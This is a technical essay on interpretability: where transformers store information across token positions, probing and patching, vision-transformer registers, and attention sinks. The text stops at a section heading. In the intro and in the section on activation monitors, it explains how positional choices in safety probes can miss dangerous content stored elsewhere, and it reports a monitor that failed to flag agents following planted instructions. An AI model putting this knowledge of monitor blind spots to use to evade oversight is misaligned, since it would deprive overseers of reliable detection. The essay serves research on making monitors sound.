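# Computation at unexpected token positions and the blind spots of activation monitors

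## How a transformer stores information at each position, and how monitors read it

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It keeps a separate internal state, a long list of numbers, for every token. The state at a full stop often holds information about much more than the full stop itself. Researchers have found that it can hold the content of a sentence, that a model can use the states at a row of dots to work out a sum, and that an image model can store information about the whole picture in patches of blank background.

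Such findings matter for safety because AI companies now run small classifiers on these internal states to catch dangerous requests. A classifier that reads one position can miss a dangerous request if the evidence lies at another. Understanding how that could happen requires knowing what a transformer stores at each position.

### A four-word prompt

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in" as an example. If each word is one token, the prompt fills four token positions, though a real model might split "Colosseum" into several tokens. A token position is a slot in the sequence, with its own state at every layer of the network.

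The model first looks up each token in a table and places the vector it finds, called the token's embedding, at that token's position. Dozens of layers then read the vector in turn, and each adds to it. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel for all the layers. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

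*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that at the first layer, the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token. So the fourth position starts out holding roughly the word "in". By the last layer, the same position has to yield a prediction. The model multiplies the final vector by a fixed table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. If the model knows where the landmark is, "Rome" scores highest. The word "in" doesn't indicate Rome, so the fourth position must have picked up information from the second at some layer in between.

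Attention does this, and nothing else could. As *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out, it is the only operation in the network that makes one token's vector depend on another's; the rest of each layer treats every position separately. An attention layer contains many heads working in parallel. A head computes three shorter vectors at each position from the residual stream there: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position t with the keys at all positions up to t, turns the matches into weights α that sum to one, and forms a weighted sum of the values:

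o_t = α_t1 v_1 + α_t2 v_2 + … + α_tt v_t

The head passes the result through one more matrix and adds it to the residual stream at position t. In the example, a head whose query at "in" matches the key at "Colosseum" puts most of its weight on position two and brings over whatever the value vector there contains. Elhage and colleagues stress that which position a head reads from is separable from what it carries across, so an observer who sees a large attention weight can infer that the head moved something but can't tell what it moved.

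The sum stops at t because the causal mask prevents a position from attending to later tokens (*DropKV*, 2026). The state at "Colosseum" therefore can't contain any information from the words "is in". The state at "in" can draw on all four positions, whose vectors already incorporate information from the tokens to their left. Information can therefore reach a position indirectly. For example, attention may move information about the landmark to "is" in one layer, then from "is" to "in" a few layers later.

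When the model continues writing after "Rome", it computes a new query at the next position, but from earlier positions it needs only the keys and values, which it has already computed. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for the KV cache, in which the software stores the keys and values of past tokens for reuse. The software fills the cache for the whole prompt in one pass, then appends one entry per layer for each new token. The model no longer uses its guesses about what might follow "The" or "is", but the keys and values of those tokens stay in the cache for as long as the text goes on.

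The cache is also the only way a later position can access earlier ones. Later positions read the keys and values that each layer computed from the earlier residual stream, not the stream itself. Whatever the last layer adds at a prompt position therefore can't reach any other position, because no attention layer remains to read it. Only an outside observer, such as a monitor, can use information added there.

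### How much room there is

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) studies two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose residual streams hold about 7,000 numbers per position at each of some 60 layers. The vocabulary has about 129,000 tokens, so identifying one takes 17 bits. At 16 bits per number, a common format, the 7,000 numbers at a single layer take up 112,000 bits. The usable capacity must be far smaller than this raw storage, but the gap is wide enough that a position can still hold much more than the identity of its token. The vector is the same length at every position, so a comma gets as much storage as "Colosseum".

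Elhage and colleagues found that in larger models the embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupy a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other layers to store information. They also believe that part of the stream is often reserved for tokens other than the present one. But they expect space in the stream to be in high demand, since a single layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. At the end of the Colosseum prompt, the state plausibly encodes, among much else, that the sentence is in English, concerns a particular landmark and states a fact about a location. At a low-information token, one that tells a reader little or nothing about the task, almost everything of interest in the state comes from elsewhere.

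### Tools for reading a state

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states. The linear kind computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the state at some layer and position, w is a list of weights and b a constant, both fitted to labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. To find out whether the state at "in" contains the landmark's continent, one would collect prompts about many landmarks, label each with its continent, fit one such classifier per continent on some of the prompts and test them on the others.

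A probe can score well even when the activations don't encode the concept it is meant to detect. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), the probe had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so it was guaranteed to fit the training data perfectly whether or not the inputs contained relevant information. The study therefore scored the probe only on examples left out of training, and reran the entire procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to measure how well it did by chance. A probe can also succeed by memorising which words carry which label. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task that gives each word type a random label. If the probe does just as well on that task, its accuracy is weak evidence that the activations encode the concept.

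The logit lens needs no training at all. It takes a state from the middle of the network and multiplies it by the model's own unembedding matrix, as if it were a final state. Out comes a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, and halfway up the Colosseum prompt that list might already feature "Italy". The method shows only what lines up with single vocabulary items, and it tends to return gibberish in early layers, where the model may write information in different coordinates. (A later refinement, the Jacobian lens, corrects for this.)

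### Tools for changing a state

Testing whether the model uses a state requires changing the state, because reading it cannot settle the question. The crudest method is to overwrite the state with zeros and see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning inside a network, so the model may fail merely because the state is unfamiliar. Overwriting with an average state is a little better. They also object that zeroing removes everything in the state at once, including the English and the landmark, so one cannot tell which loss caused the failure.

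Activation patching is more selective. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its states, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the state at one layer and position with the saved one. The researcher compares the resulting scores for "Paris" and "Rome", then repeats the process for other layers and positions. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, any shift toward "Paris" comes from information about the landmark. Position two (the landmark) should matter in early layers and position four (the last word) in late ones, with the change occurring where attention moves the information. The same procedure locates information about the language if the two prompts are instead English and Italian versions of the same sentence.

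The direction of the swap determines what a patch tests. Patching a state from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether that state is enough to restore the behaviour, while patching from the spoiled run into the working one tests whether the model needs the original state. If two positions hold copies of the same fact, spoiling one changes nothing because the model can still read the other. Restoring one fact also changes nothing if the model needs a second fact that is still missing. A single patch with no effect is therefore weak evidence that the position is idle.

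A KV-cache transplant is activation patching applied to whole positions. Brauer and colleagues copy the keys and values at chosen positions from a donor run into a target run, then let the model answer. This replaces exactly what later positions can read from the chosen ones and leaves the question in place.

### Decodable, used, specific to the question

Suppose a probe at the full stop of a sentence predicts the sentence's topic with 95% accuracy. It is tempting to say that the model keeps the topic there. That runs together three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

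- The information is decodable at the position: an outside classifier can recover it.
- The model's output depends on the position: damaging or replacing the state changes what the model prints.
- The position does work specific to the question: its state carries content about this question, and moving it into a run on another question pulls the answer toward the first one's.

Some positions, called attention sinks, receive a large share of attention whatever their content. Zeroing the state at one of them might ruin the output even if that state were much the same for every question. Swapping the states between two questions distinguishes this case from one where the state holds information specific to the question, because swapping identical states changes nothing.

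Brauer and colleagues placed a row of 100 filler dots between the question and the answer slot, with questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. They made 500 pairs of questions that shared the number to add but differed in the fact, then copied the cache from one question (the donor) into the other (the target) only at the dots. The donor's answer rose from about 96th to about 11th in the model's ranking for the target question, so the dots held information about the particular question and the model used it. The model gave the donor's answer only 13% of the time, which shows that its answer also depended on information outside the dots.

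Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, apply a similar rule from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, on which evidence from one rung does not justify claims on the next. Their worked example is refusal. A good probe shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. A successful intervention shows that changing the states there changes refusal under the conditions tested, which may not cover new, cleverly written prompts. Transplanting states between matched questions is still evidence from this interventional rung, though it gives a sharper comparison than zeroing them out.

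A probe can succeed even when the model never uses the information it reads. Suppose a head copies information about the landmark from position two to position four, and the copy includes a by-product, a direction whose value is +1 if the landmark's name has more than eight letters and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose also that every later layer and the unembedding matrix multiply that direction by zero. A probe for "long name" at position four will still score close to 100%, because it has its own weights and can use that direction. Changing the +1 for "Colosseum" to −1 changes the probe's output but not the probability that the model prints "Rome".

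*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out that changing a state along a direction that all downstream components map to zero cannot alter the model's predictions. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

One probe for true and false statements relied only partly on the features that drove the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the states this probe reads in Google's Gemma-2-9B into thousands of component features. The features that weighed most in the probe overlapped by only about 12% with those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing features common to both groups flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's true-or-false answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that mattered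 only to the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the features were ranked on one half of the data and tested on the other, the difference was smaller, with shared features flipping 12% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%.

A probe can also read information from a state that no longer affects the model's answer. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image transformer to count black shapes on a grid, where each patch of the image takes up one position. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a patch containing a shape with over 90% accuracy, but replacing the state there no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but replacing the state of a single patch could change the answer from one to two. The model was small and the images were artificial,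 but anyone choosing layers by probe accuracy would have picked the ones where replacing a patch's state no longer changed the answer.

### From probes to monitors

An activation monitor is a deployed system that raises alarms from internal activations, usually through probes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, write the rule roughly as follows: raise an alarm if

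σ(f(X) + b) > τ

where X collects the states at all positions at one fixed layer, f boils them down to a single number and τ is the threshold. Their work informed the misuse probes that Google now runs in Gemini. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built a production-grade system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a more expensive second stage.

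Activation monitors are attractive because they add only a little arithmetic to the states the model already computes in order to answer. Kramár and colleagues report that they use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute of a monitor that is itself a language model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at about a millionth, compared with a different set of monitors. Anthropic's company summary, *next generation constitutional classifiers*, reports about 1% extra compute for the complete two-stage system, down from 23.7% for the previous generation.

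What a monitor does not get is secret knowledge. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, observes that a model's activations are a fixed function of its input, so an ideal classifier with unlimited resources could do at least as well from the input alone. The model has merely done much of the work already. Gao also warns against judging a monitor by how well it ranks cases. One monitor, watching an AI agent that had just read planted instructions, gave unsafe attempts a higher score than safe ones about 92% of the time. With its threshold set for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. (Gao had wanted at least 40 such cases, so the figure is only suggestive.)

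Before setting a threshold, the designer has to choose which layers and positions the monitor will read. Kramár and colleagues use one layer from the middle of the model, McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 by cross-validation, and Cunningham and colleagues also allow for joining several layers together. The positions whose activations the monitor uses are called readout positions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* reads only the last token of the prompt, which is appealing because the causal mask lets that position draw on the whole prompt and the model is about to answer. A monitor that reads many positions needs a pooling rule to turn them into one score, such as the average, the maximum or a weighted average with learned weights.

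Each choice of layers, positions and pooling assumes something about where the model stores the relevant information. Ordinary training gives the model no reason to store it where a probe looks. The last prompt token can read from every earlier position, but its activations need not contain a copy of what is stored there. For example, a model might store the gist of an alarming sentence at that sentence's full stop and retrieve it only when needed, several words into the answer. A probe on the last prompt token would then find little. An average over ten thousand positions would include the full stop, but at only one ten-thousandth of the weight.

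## Image models that store global information in background patches

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares, called patches, and treats each patch as a token. Most versions add a class token, whose final state serves as a summary of the whole image. Vision transformers have no causal mask, so every position can attend to every other, and the state at a patch of blank sky can contain information about an aeroplane elsewhere in the image. Because the patches form a grid, researchers can display their states as a map and see which ones look out of place.

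In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) started from the observation that LOST, a program that finds objects in photographs without any labels, worked well on a model called DINO but poorly on its successor, DINOv2. LOST compares the states at different patches, so it relies on each state representing what its patch shows. DINOv2 was otherwise strong at tasks that need detail about each part of an image, but maps of its attention showed bright spots scattered over empty background.

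### Long vectors in empty places

The states at those spots had unusually large norms (vector lengths). In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch states at the output had norms between 0 and 100, but a separate group had much larger norms. Darcet and colleagues set a cutoff of 150 by hand, and 2.37% of patches exceeded it. These outliers began to separate from the other patches around layer 15 of 40. They appeared only after the first third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

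To see where the outliers appeared, the researchers compared each patch with its four neighbours before the first attention layer. Outliers tended to appear in patches that closely resembled their neighbours, as patches of plain background do. They were also more common near the edges of the image, since photographers usually put the subject in the middle.

Linear models trained on single patch states recovered less local information from outliers than from normal patches. They correctly predicted a normal patch's position in the grid 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. The input to the first layer includes every patch's position, so the network must have discarded or overwritten it in the outliers. The error in reconstructing a patch's own pixels was also higher for outliers, at 25.2 compared with 18.4.

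The outliers held much more information about the whole image than normal patches did. Darcet and colleagues picked one patch at random from each image and trained a classifier to name the image's category from that patch alone. On photographs of aircraft, the classifier was right 17.1% of the time with a normal patch and 79.1% with an outlier, compared with 87.3% using the class token. On cars, the figures were 10.8%, 85.2% and 91.5%. The gap between normal patches and outliers was much smaller on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where the figures were 65.8%, 69.0% and 86.0%.

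Darcet and colleagues proposed that large, sufficiently trained models learn to recognise redundant patches and use them to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. Their classifiers provide evidence only about storage. Masked autoencoders, which learn only by filling in hidden patches, showed no such artifacts. The researchers suspect this is because training only on local detail does not encourage a model to gather global information.

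### Adding registers

Darcet and colleagues remedied this by giving the model other positions in which to store global information. They added a few extra tokens to the input, with learned starting values that are the same for every image, and discarded them at the output. They called these tokens registers, after the small storage locations in a computer's processor. An earlier language model, the Memory Transformer, had used similar tokens to improve translation.

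The team trained DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP with and without registers. DeiT-III learns from category labels, and OpenCLIP learns to match images with captions. Adding registers removed the high-norm outliers from the patches in all three. In DINOv2, the high norms and the global information moved to the registers. A classifier identifying aircraft scored 73.3% when given an outlier patch from a model without registers, and 71.1% when given the register from a model that had one. The normal patches held about as much local information as before.

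Adding registers also improved LOST's results on DINOv2, raising the share of images in which it located an object correctly from 35.3% to 55.4% on one benchmark, though the original DINO had reached 61.9%. The share rose from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III but fell slightly for OpenCLIP, from 38.8% to 37.1%. Other scores barely changed, with DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy going from 84.3% to 84.8%. One register was enough to remove the visible artifacts, but Darcet and colleagues generally used four, which added less than 2% to the computation.

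### The neurons that create the outliers

Adding registers this way requires training a model from scratch. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) shows how to add one to a trained model and identifies what creates the outliers. In a base-sized OpenCLIP model, the outliers appear at layer 6, immediately after the part of the layer that processes each position separately. Fewer than ten neurons in that part have consistently high activations at outlier patches across images.

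Jiang and colleagues call these register neurons. To find them automatically, they average each neuron's activation at the outlier positions over many images and keep the neurons with the highest averages. To move an outlier, they take each register neuron's highest activation anywhere in the image, write it at a position they choose and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm then appears at the chosen position and draws the class token's attention there. The researchers could arrange the outliers in the shape of a heart. The same edit to randomly chosen neurons had little effect.

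They then appended an extra token, filled with zeros, and moved the outliers onto it. In the large DINOv2 model, a classifier reading only this token reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, the same as one reading an outlier patch in the unedited model. The class token gave 85.6%, and a patch from the centre of the image gave 73.3%. The added token had no pixels, so the classifier's information about the image must have come from other positions. Moving the outliers also raised LOST's success rate from 32.2% to 53.8%, compared with 56.2% for a version of the model trained with registers.

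The edit also gives causal evidence that a patch loses its local content when it becomes an outlier. CLIP models tend to misidentify objects that have a misleading word written on them. When Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the patches containing the word, the share of images that fooled the model fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the word in the image instead lowered the share to 7.6%.

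### What replicated

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the DINOv2 experiments and extended them to other models, including the hierarchical models Swin and PVT, which process an image in stages of decreasing resolution. For the classifier tests, they counted the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model as outliers, whether or not those tokens formed a separate group. The table gives the result for normal patches first, then for outliers. Pixel errors are comparable only within a row.

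| Model | Position named correctly | Pixel error | Image classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, giant | 45.5% / 7.6% | 337 / 926 | 50.0% / 68.3% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.8% / 8.2% | 573 / 984 | 59.2% / 69.5% |
| DeiT-III, medium | 7.5% / 7.1% | 801 / 1,506 | 69.2% / 79.0% |
| DINOv2, small | 28.1% / 19.2% | 383 / 522 | 55.6% / 57.0% |
| Swin, small | 19.4% / 13.4% | 3,945 / 3,687 | 74.1% / 76.2% |
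| PVT, b2 | 37.8% / 100% | 3,826 / 5,132 | 69.3% / 63.5% |

The central finding held up in the giant DINOv2, the model that Darcet and colleagues had studied most closely. Its outliers lost local information and carried global information, and the gap between outlier and normal patches in ImageNet classification was 18 points rather than 3. Outliers also carried more global information in OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, with a gap of about 10 points in each. The loss of local information was less clear in those two models, because outliers were worse for reconstructing pixels but about as good as normal patches for identifying the exact position. In the small DINOv2, which has no true outliers and served as a contrast, the two groups of patches differed little in classification.

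The link between outliers and redundant background held for the same three models. In the giant DINOv2, outliers were about 2.5 times as likely as normal patches to lie in low-information areas. Swin showed only a slight tendency, and PVT showed none. PVT also reversed the main result, because position could be predicted perfectly from its outliers, and they were worse than normal patches for classifying the image. Baxevanakis and colleagues attribute the position result to PVT's convolutions, which preserve spatial information throughout the network.

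Size was a poor predictor of which models had outliers. All the large models had them, but so did several small ones, and the base-sized OpenCLIP had at least as many as a much larger version. Darcet and colleagues had already noticed outliers in base-sized OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models. Patches can also draw a lot of attention without having high-norm states, as Baxevanakis and colleagues found in the large DINOv2.

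Registers cleaned up DINOv2's attention maps, and models with registers scored between 0.4 and 0.7 points higher on ImageNet. But a classifier that used the class token and the average patch did not consistently improve when it was also given the registers. Much of the information registers hold about an image's category is probably also in the class token.

### A rival explanation

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that high norms are a symptom of something more general. They score each patch by how closely the direction of its state matches that of the class token's state. Their main measure, Point-in-Box, is the share of images in which the highest-scoring patch lies inside the box around the labelled object. A ResNet, an older kind of image network without attention, scored 68.4% when they compared its patches with its average state. A vision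 transformer scored 42.7%, so its highest-scoring patch was more often background than object.

Adding registers removed the high norms but left Point-in-Box at 41.5%. In OpenCLIP, the score fell from 39.8% to 37.6%. The original DINO has no high-norm patches, yet its vision transformer scored 45.3%, compared with 71.1% for a ResNet trained the same way. If high norms caused the mismatch, removing them should have raised the score, and DINO should not have had the mismatch.

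Shi and colleagues call their explanation lazy aggregation. Training usually rewards a model for getting the whole image right, not for keeping each patch's content in place. Attention lets information about the object spread to any patch, and most patches in a typical photograph are background. The easiest way to summarize the image well may be to spread that information across the background and collect it from there.

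The timing fits this account. In a model trained on ImageNet labels, Point-in-Box stayed between about 42% and 44% throughout training while accuracy climbed. The high-norm outliers in DINOv2 appeared only after a third of training, but that was a different model with a different training objective. Restricting attention in every layer to small windows raised Point-in-Box from 50.1% to 59.8% in a small model. In another model, using larger patches, which leaves fewer background tokens, raised it from 44% to 52%. Both changes also lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points, so they affected more than the behaviour under study.

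The remedy that Shi and colleagues propose provides better evidence. They build the image summary separately for each dimension of the state, averaging only the patches whose values change least under a smoothing filter. This change in how the model aggregates information raised Point-in-Box from 42.7% to 55.1% and also removed the high norms. Removing the high norms with registers, by contrast, did not change where the best match to the summary was.

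When the researchers masked the highest-scoring patches in the input image, accuracy did not fall even with more than half the patches masked, whereas masking the lowest-scoring patches reduced it greatly. This shows that the model doesn't need the pixels of the high-scoring patches, but it may still need their positions, because a masked patch keeps its place in the sequence and can still receive information from elsewhere.

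Both accounts hold that information about the whole image ends up in background patches, and both attribute this to training goals that reward a global summary. They disagree about whether registers solve the problem, partly because they measure different things. LOST compares patches with one another, and registers greatly improved its results on DINOv2. Point-in-Box compares patches with the class token. A high Point-in-Box score could also come partly from a component that is the same in every image, so the score alone can't show how much information a background patch holds about a particular image.

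### Whether the model uses what it stores

Darcet and colleagues applied their classifiers to patch states at the model's output, after the last attention layer, so some of the information they found may never have reached any other position. Later studies changed the states to test whether the model uses them.

Jiang and colleagues switched off the register neurons in the base-sized OpenCLIP model, so that no outliers formed, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. Accuracy returned to 71.3% when they gave each attention head one fixed key and one fixed value, the averages of what their added register had supplied over 1,000 images. A fixed key and value contain nothing about the picture being classified, so for this task the model needed something for its attention heads to read, but not information about the picture stored in the outliers.

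Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, found the same pattern in trained registers. Setting the registers to zero in the small DINOv3, a later model in the family, cut classification accuracy from 62.0% to 25.4%. Replacing them at every layer with registers from other images left accuracy at 62.0%. The swap also preserved performance on segmentation, which labels each part of the image. A probe could read the image's category from individual registers, but classification did not depend on that information being there. Replacing the class token with its average reduced accuracy to 0.1%, so replacement does detect image-specific content where the model relies on it. The tests covered only small and base-sized models, and the DINOv2 models of those sizes do not develop outliers of their own.

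*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) examines attention heads that concentrate on a single position, often a patch in the deeper layers. Some of these positions add a substantial shared update to the rest of the image. Removing this contribution changed the final patch states considerably, but replacing it with the contribution from another image changed them much less than replacing it with an ordinary patch's value. So in the heads tested, most of what these positions contributed was the same for every image. Language models also develop high-norm tokens, and there too the question is how much of what they contribute is specific to the input.

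*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) examined the highest-norm patches at layer 8 of the small DINOv2, a size in which neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found true outliers. Removing the most active features from the states of these patches changed the model's representation by only 0.31%, compared with 48.17% for registers. Because the patches may not have been true outliers, this is weak evidence that outliers hold little beyond texture and background. Removing the least active register features changed the representation almost as much (47.05%), which suggests the model was reacting to disturbed registers rather than to the loss of particular content.

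It is well established that in several standard vision transformers, a few background patches lose much of their own content and store enough information about the whole image to classify it. The evidence for computation in these patches is much weaker. None of these experiments shows a model working something out in a background patch, and the swaps suggest that ordinary classification and segmentation depend little on the image-specific part of what registers hold. Finer distinctions, such as between models of car, might depend on it more. A direct test would copy the outlier patches from a picture of one car into a picture of another and check whether the model's answer shifted toward the first car. Fesser and colleagues came closest with their swaps between images, but they measured how far the patch states moved, not whether the model's answer changed.

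## Attention sinks: empty resting places or carriers of information

In language models, the positions whose state vectors have abnormally large norms are mostly the first token and punctuation marks, and they draw much of the attention. Like the background patches of an image model, these attention sinks might hold information gathered from other positions. Or they might exist only because a head must put its attention somewhere, even when no token is relevant to it.

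### Why the weight has to go somewhere

A head converts its match scores into weights with a function called the softmax. If the query at position t has a score of s_j with the key at position j, the weight on position j is

α_tj = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_t))

A head's attention weights are always positive and sum to one. A head that copies information about landmarks has nothing relevant to copy in the prompt "The answer is in". If all four keys score 0 with the query at "in", each position gets a weight of 0.25, and the head adds the average of four irrelevant value vectors to the state.

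Now suppose that the key at "The" scores 5 with almost any query. Since e^5 is about 148, "The" gets 148/151, or 98% of the weight, leaving 2% for the other three positions. If the value vector at "The" is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing by default. It becomes active when there is a match. In "The Colosseum is in", for example, the landmark might score 8, which gives it 95% of the weight and leaves "The" with 5%.

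Designers can also build this option into the softmax. OpenAI's GPT-OSS adds one trainable number to each head's softmax, according to MIT HAN Lab's account of how its researchers discovered attention sinks. If that number contributed 148 to the denominator, the four weights in the landmark-free prompt would add up to less than 3%, and no token would have to serve as the sink.

### Massive activations

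*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports sinks besides the first token, including newlines, full stops, commas and light words such as "the" and "of". Many of these tokens have massive activations, which are extreme values in a few channels (individual entries of the state vector).

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces where the extreme values come from. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, the second layer's feed-forward block, the part of the layer that processes each position separately, writes them into the residual stream. They stay there until a block near the end of the model adds their opposite and cancels them.

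The first token produces massive activations because it can attend only to itself. Early attention layers therefore apply the same transformation to it in every prompt, which turns its state toward a direction that the feed-forward block greatly amplifies. In seven models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did so elsewhere. The states of full stops and newlines turn toward the same direction for a similar reason, since many early heads at these positions attend mostly to the token itself, regardless of what came before.

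Researchers still disagree about exactly what triggers the spikes. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that they appear abruptly in one layer and then keep their direction. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an assumption behind an earlier explanation holds for only a few models, and traces the spikes to a single input channel crossing a threshold.

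Normalization affects what later heads can read from such a position, because it rescales each state to a standard length before a block reads it. Suppose a state has 4,096 channels with values around 1, and so a length of 64. If one channel jumps to 2,000, the length rises to about 2,000, and rescaling the state to 64 shrinks every other channel to about 3% of its size. Sun and colleagues found that different tokens with massive activations were nearly identical after normalization. A probe on the residual stream might still recover the differences between full stops, but the model's own heads receive that information very weakly.

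Attention sinks can form without massive activations. When Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with normalization replaced by a different function, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 153, while their measure of how common sinks are rose from 46% to 61%. Adding gates that could turn down each head's output depending on the current state eliminated the sinks with little effect on the model's predictions, as one would expect if heads had been using the sinks to do nothing.

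### Drains and the compression of middle layers

On this first reading, a sink absorbs unneeded attention. It also limits how much information mixes between positions. Each time a head averages over other positions, the states become slightly more alike, and over dozens of layers they could become hard to tell apart.

Many models begin every text with the same special marker. The causal mask prevents this first token from attending to later ones, so its state is identical for every prompt, as Cancedda (2024) points out in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*. It therefore can't contain anything about the question. Ruscio (2025), in *What Are You Sinking?*, proposes that sinks provide a stable reference point for the model's internal coordinates. A reference point would not need to hold information about the prompt either.

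Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, connected these sinks to the way states in a model's middle layers seem to become much simpler. They stacked the states at all positions into a matrix and used a form of entropy to measure how evenly its content spreads over different directions. In models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters, this entropy collapsed at the same layers where the first token's norm jumped and heads began to attend to it.

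They divide the network into three phases:

- In roughly the first 20% of layers, heads spread their attention widely and positions exchange information. In some models this phase lasts only one layer.
- From about 20% to 85% of the depth, massive activations are present, entropy is low and many heads rest on the first token.
- In the last 15%, the norms even out and heads attend more to nearby tokens.

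To test the cause, the researchers removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token in LLaMA3 8B. Entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to its usual 0.02, and the share of heads using the first token as a sink fell from at least 85% to zero. In Pythia 410M, similar edits removed the compression but not the sinks, which fits the finding that sinks can form without massive activations.

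"Compression" can suggest that the middle layers discard information at ordinary positions, but the measure does not establish this. The researchers proved that

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

where σ₁² is the matrix's content along its strongest direction, M is the squared length of the first token's state, R is the sum of the squared lengths of all the others, and α, between 0 and 1, is how closely the others align with the first. Take 999 states of length 1 and a first state of length 1,000. Then M is 1,000,000 and R is 999, so at least 99.9% of the total lies along one direction, even if the other 999 states are as varied as ever. The low entropy may reflect little more than one very long vector.

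The amount of attention the sink receives varies with the prompt even when the sink's state is constant, so a monitor could use it. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* describes a detector of false statements that uses only the amount of attention that sinks receive. The classifier relied more on sinks whose value vectors have large norms, which hints that some sinks do more than absorb attention.

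### Catch, tag, release

A sink at a full stop in the middle of a text can attend to everything before it, so the argument from the causal mask doesn't apply. In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) propose that such later sinks label groups of tokens, though they accept that the first token may just absorb excess attention.

The mechanism is easiest to follow in a toy task, where a two-layer model must average the numbers after a separator. Given 4, 9, separator, 2, 6, 7, the answer is 5. Each state has one channel for the number and one for a tag.

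1. Catch: in the first layer, the separator's key matches so strongly that 2, 6 and 7 put almost all their attention on it. The causal mask prevents 4 and 9 from seeing it.
2. Tag: the separator's value vector is zero in the number channel and very large in the tag channel. The head copies it to 2, 6 and 7, which keep their numbers and gain a large tag.
3. Release: the tagged states continue through the residual stream. In the second layer, the last position attends equally to every position with a large tag and ignores the rest, so it averages 2, 6 and 7.

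Zhang and colleagues prove that a model with these particular weights gets the right answer as the tag grows. Other weights might also work, so the theorem does not establish their claim that the mechanism is necessary for averaging.

For evidence from a real model, they ran a prompt through Phi-3 Medium. One head in layer 3 had two sinks, and its outputs at other positions formed two clusters, depending on which sink each position attended to. The states entering the feed-forward block of layer 17 were grouped similarly, so the tags were still decodable many layers later, though this doesn't prove the model used them. The clusters also imply that the two sinks supplied different values. This is hard to reconcile with the near-identical states that Sun and colleagues found, unless these sinks lacked massive activations at that depth or small differences between their states were enough to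 separate the clusters.

They also compressed Phi-3 Medium to half its size by three methods, only one of which preserved the weight structure behind the sinks. Without worked examples in the prompt, the three versions performed about equally on a test of general knowledge. As they added up to five examples, the version with its sinks intact did better than the other two, one of which did not improve at all. This fits the idea that tags help a model keep examples apart, but the compression methods also altered many other weights.

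A revised version of the work, *Attention Sinks*, adds probes that could read from the tags whether a statement was true. Such tags would carry information about the text itself as well as marking where a segment begins. The revision also reports that the mechanism spans more heads in reasoning models.

### Sinks that appear halfway through the network

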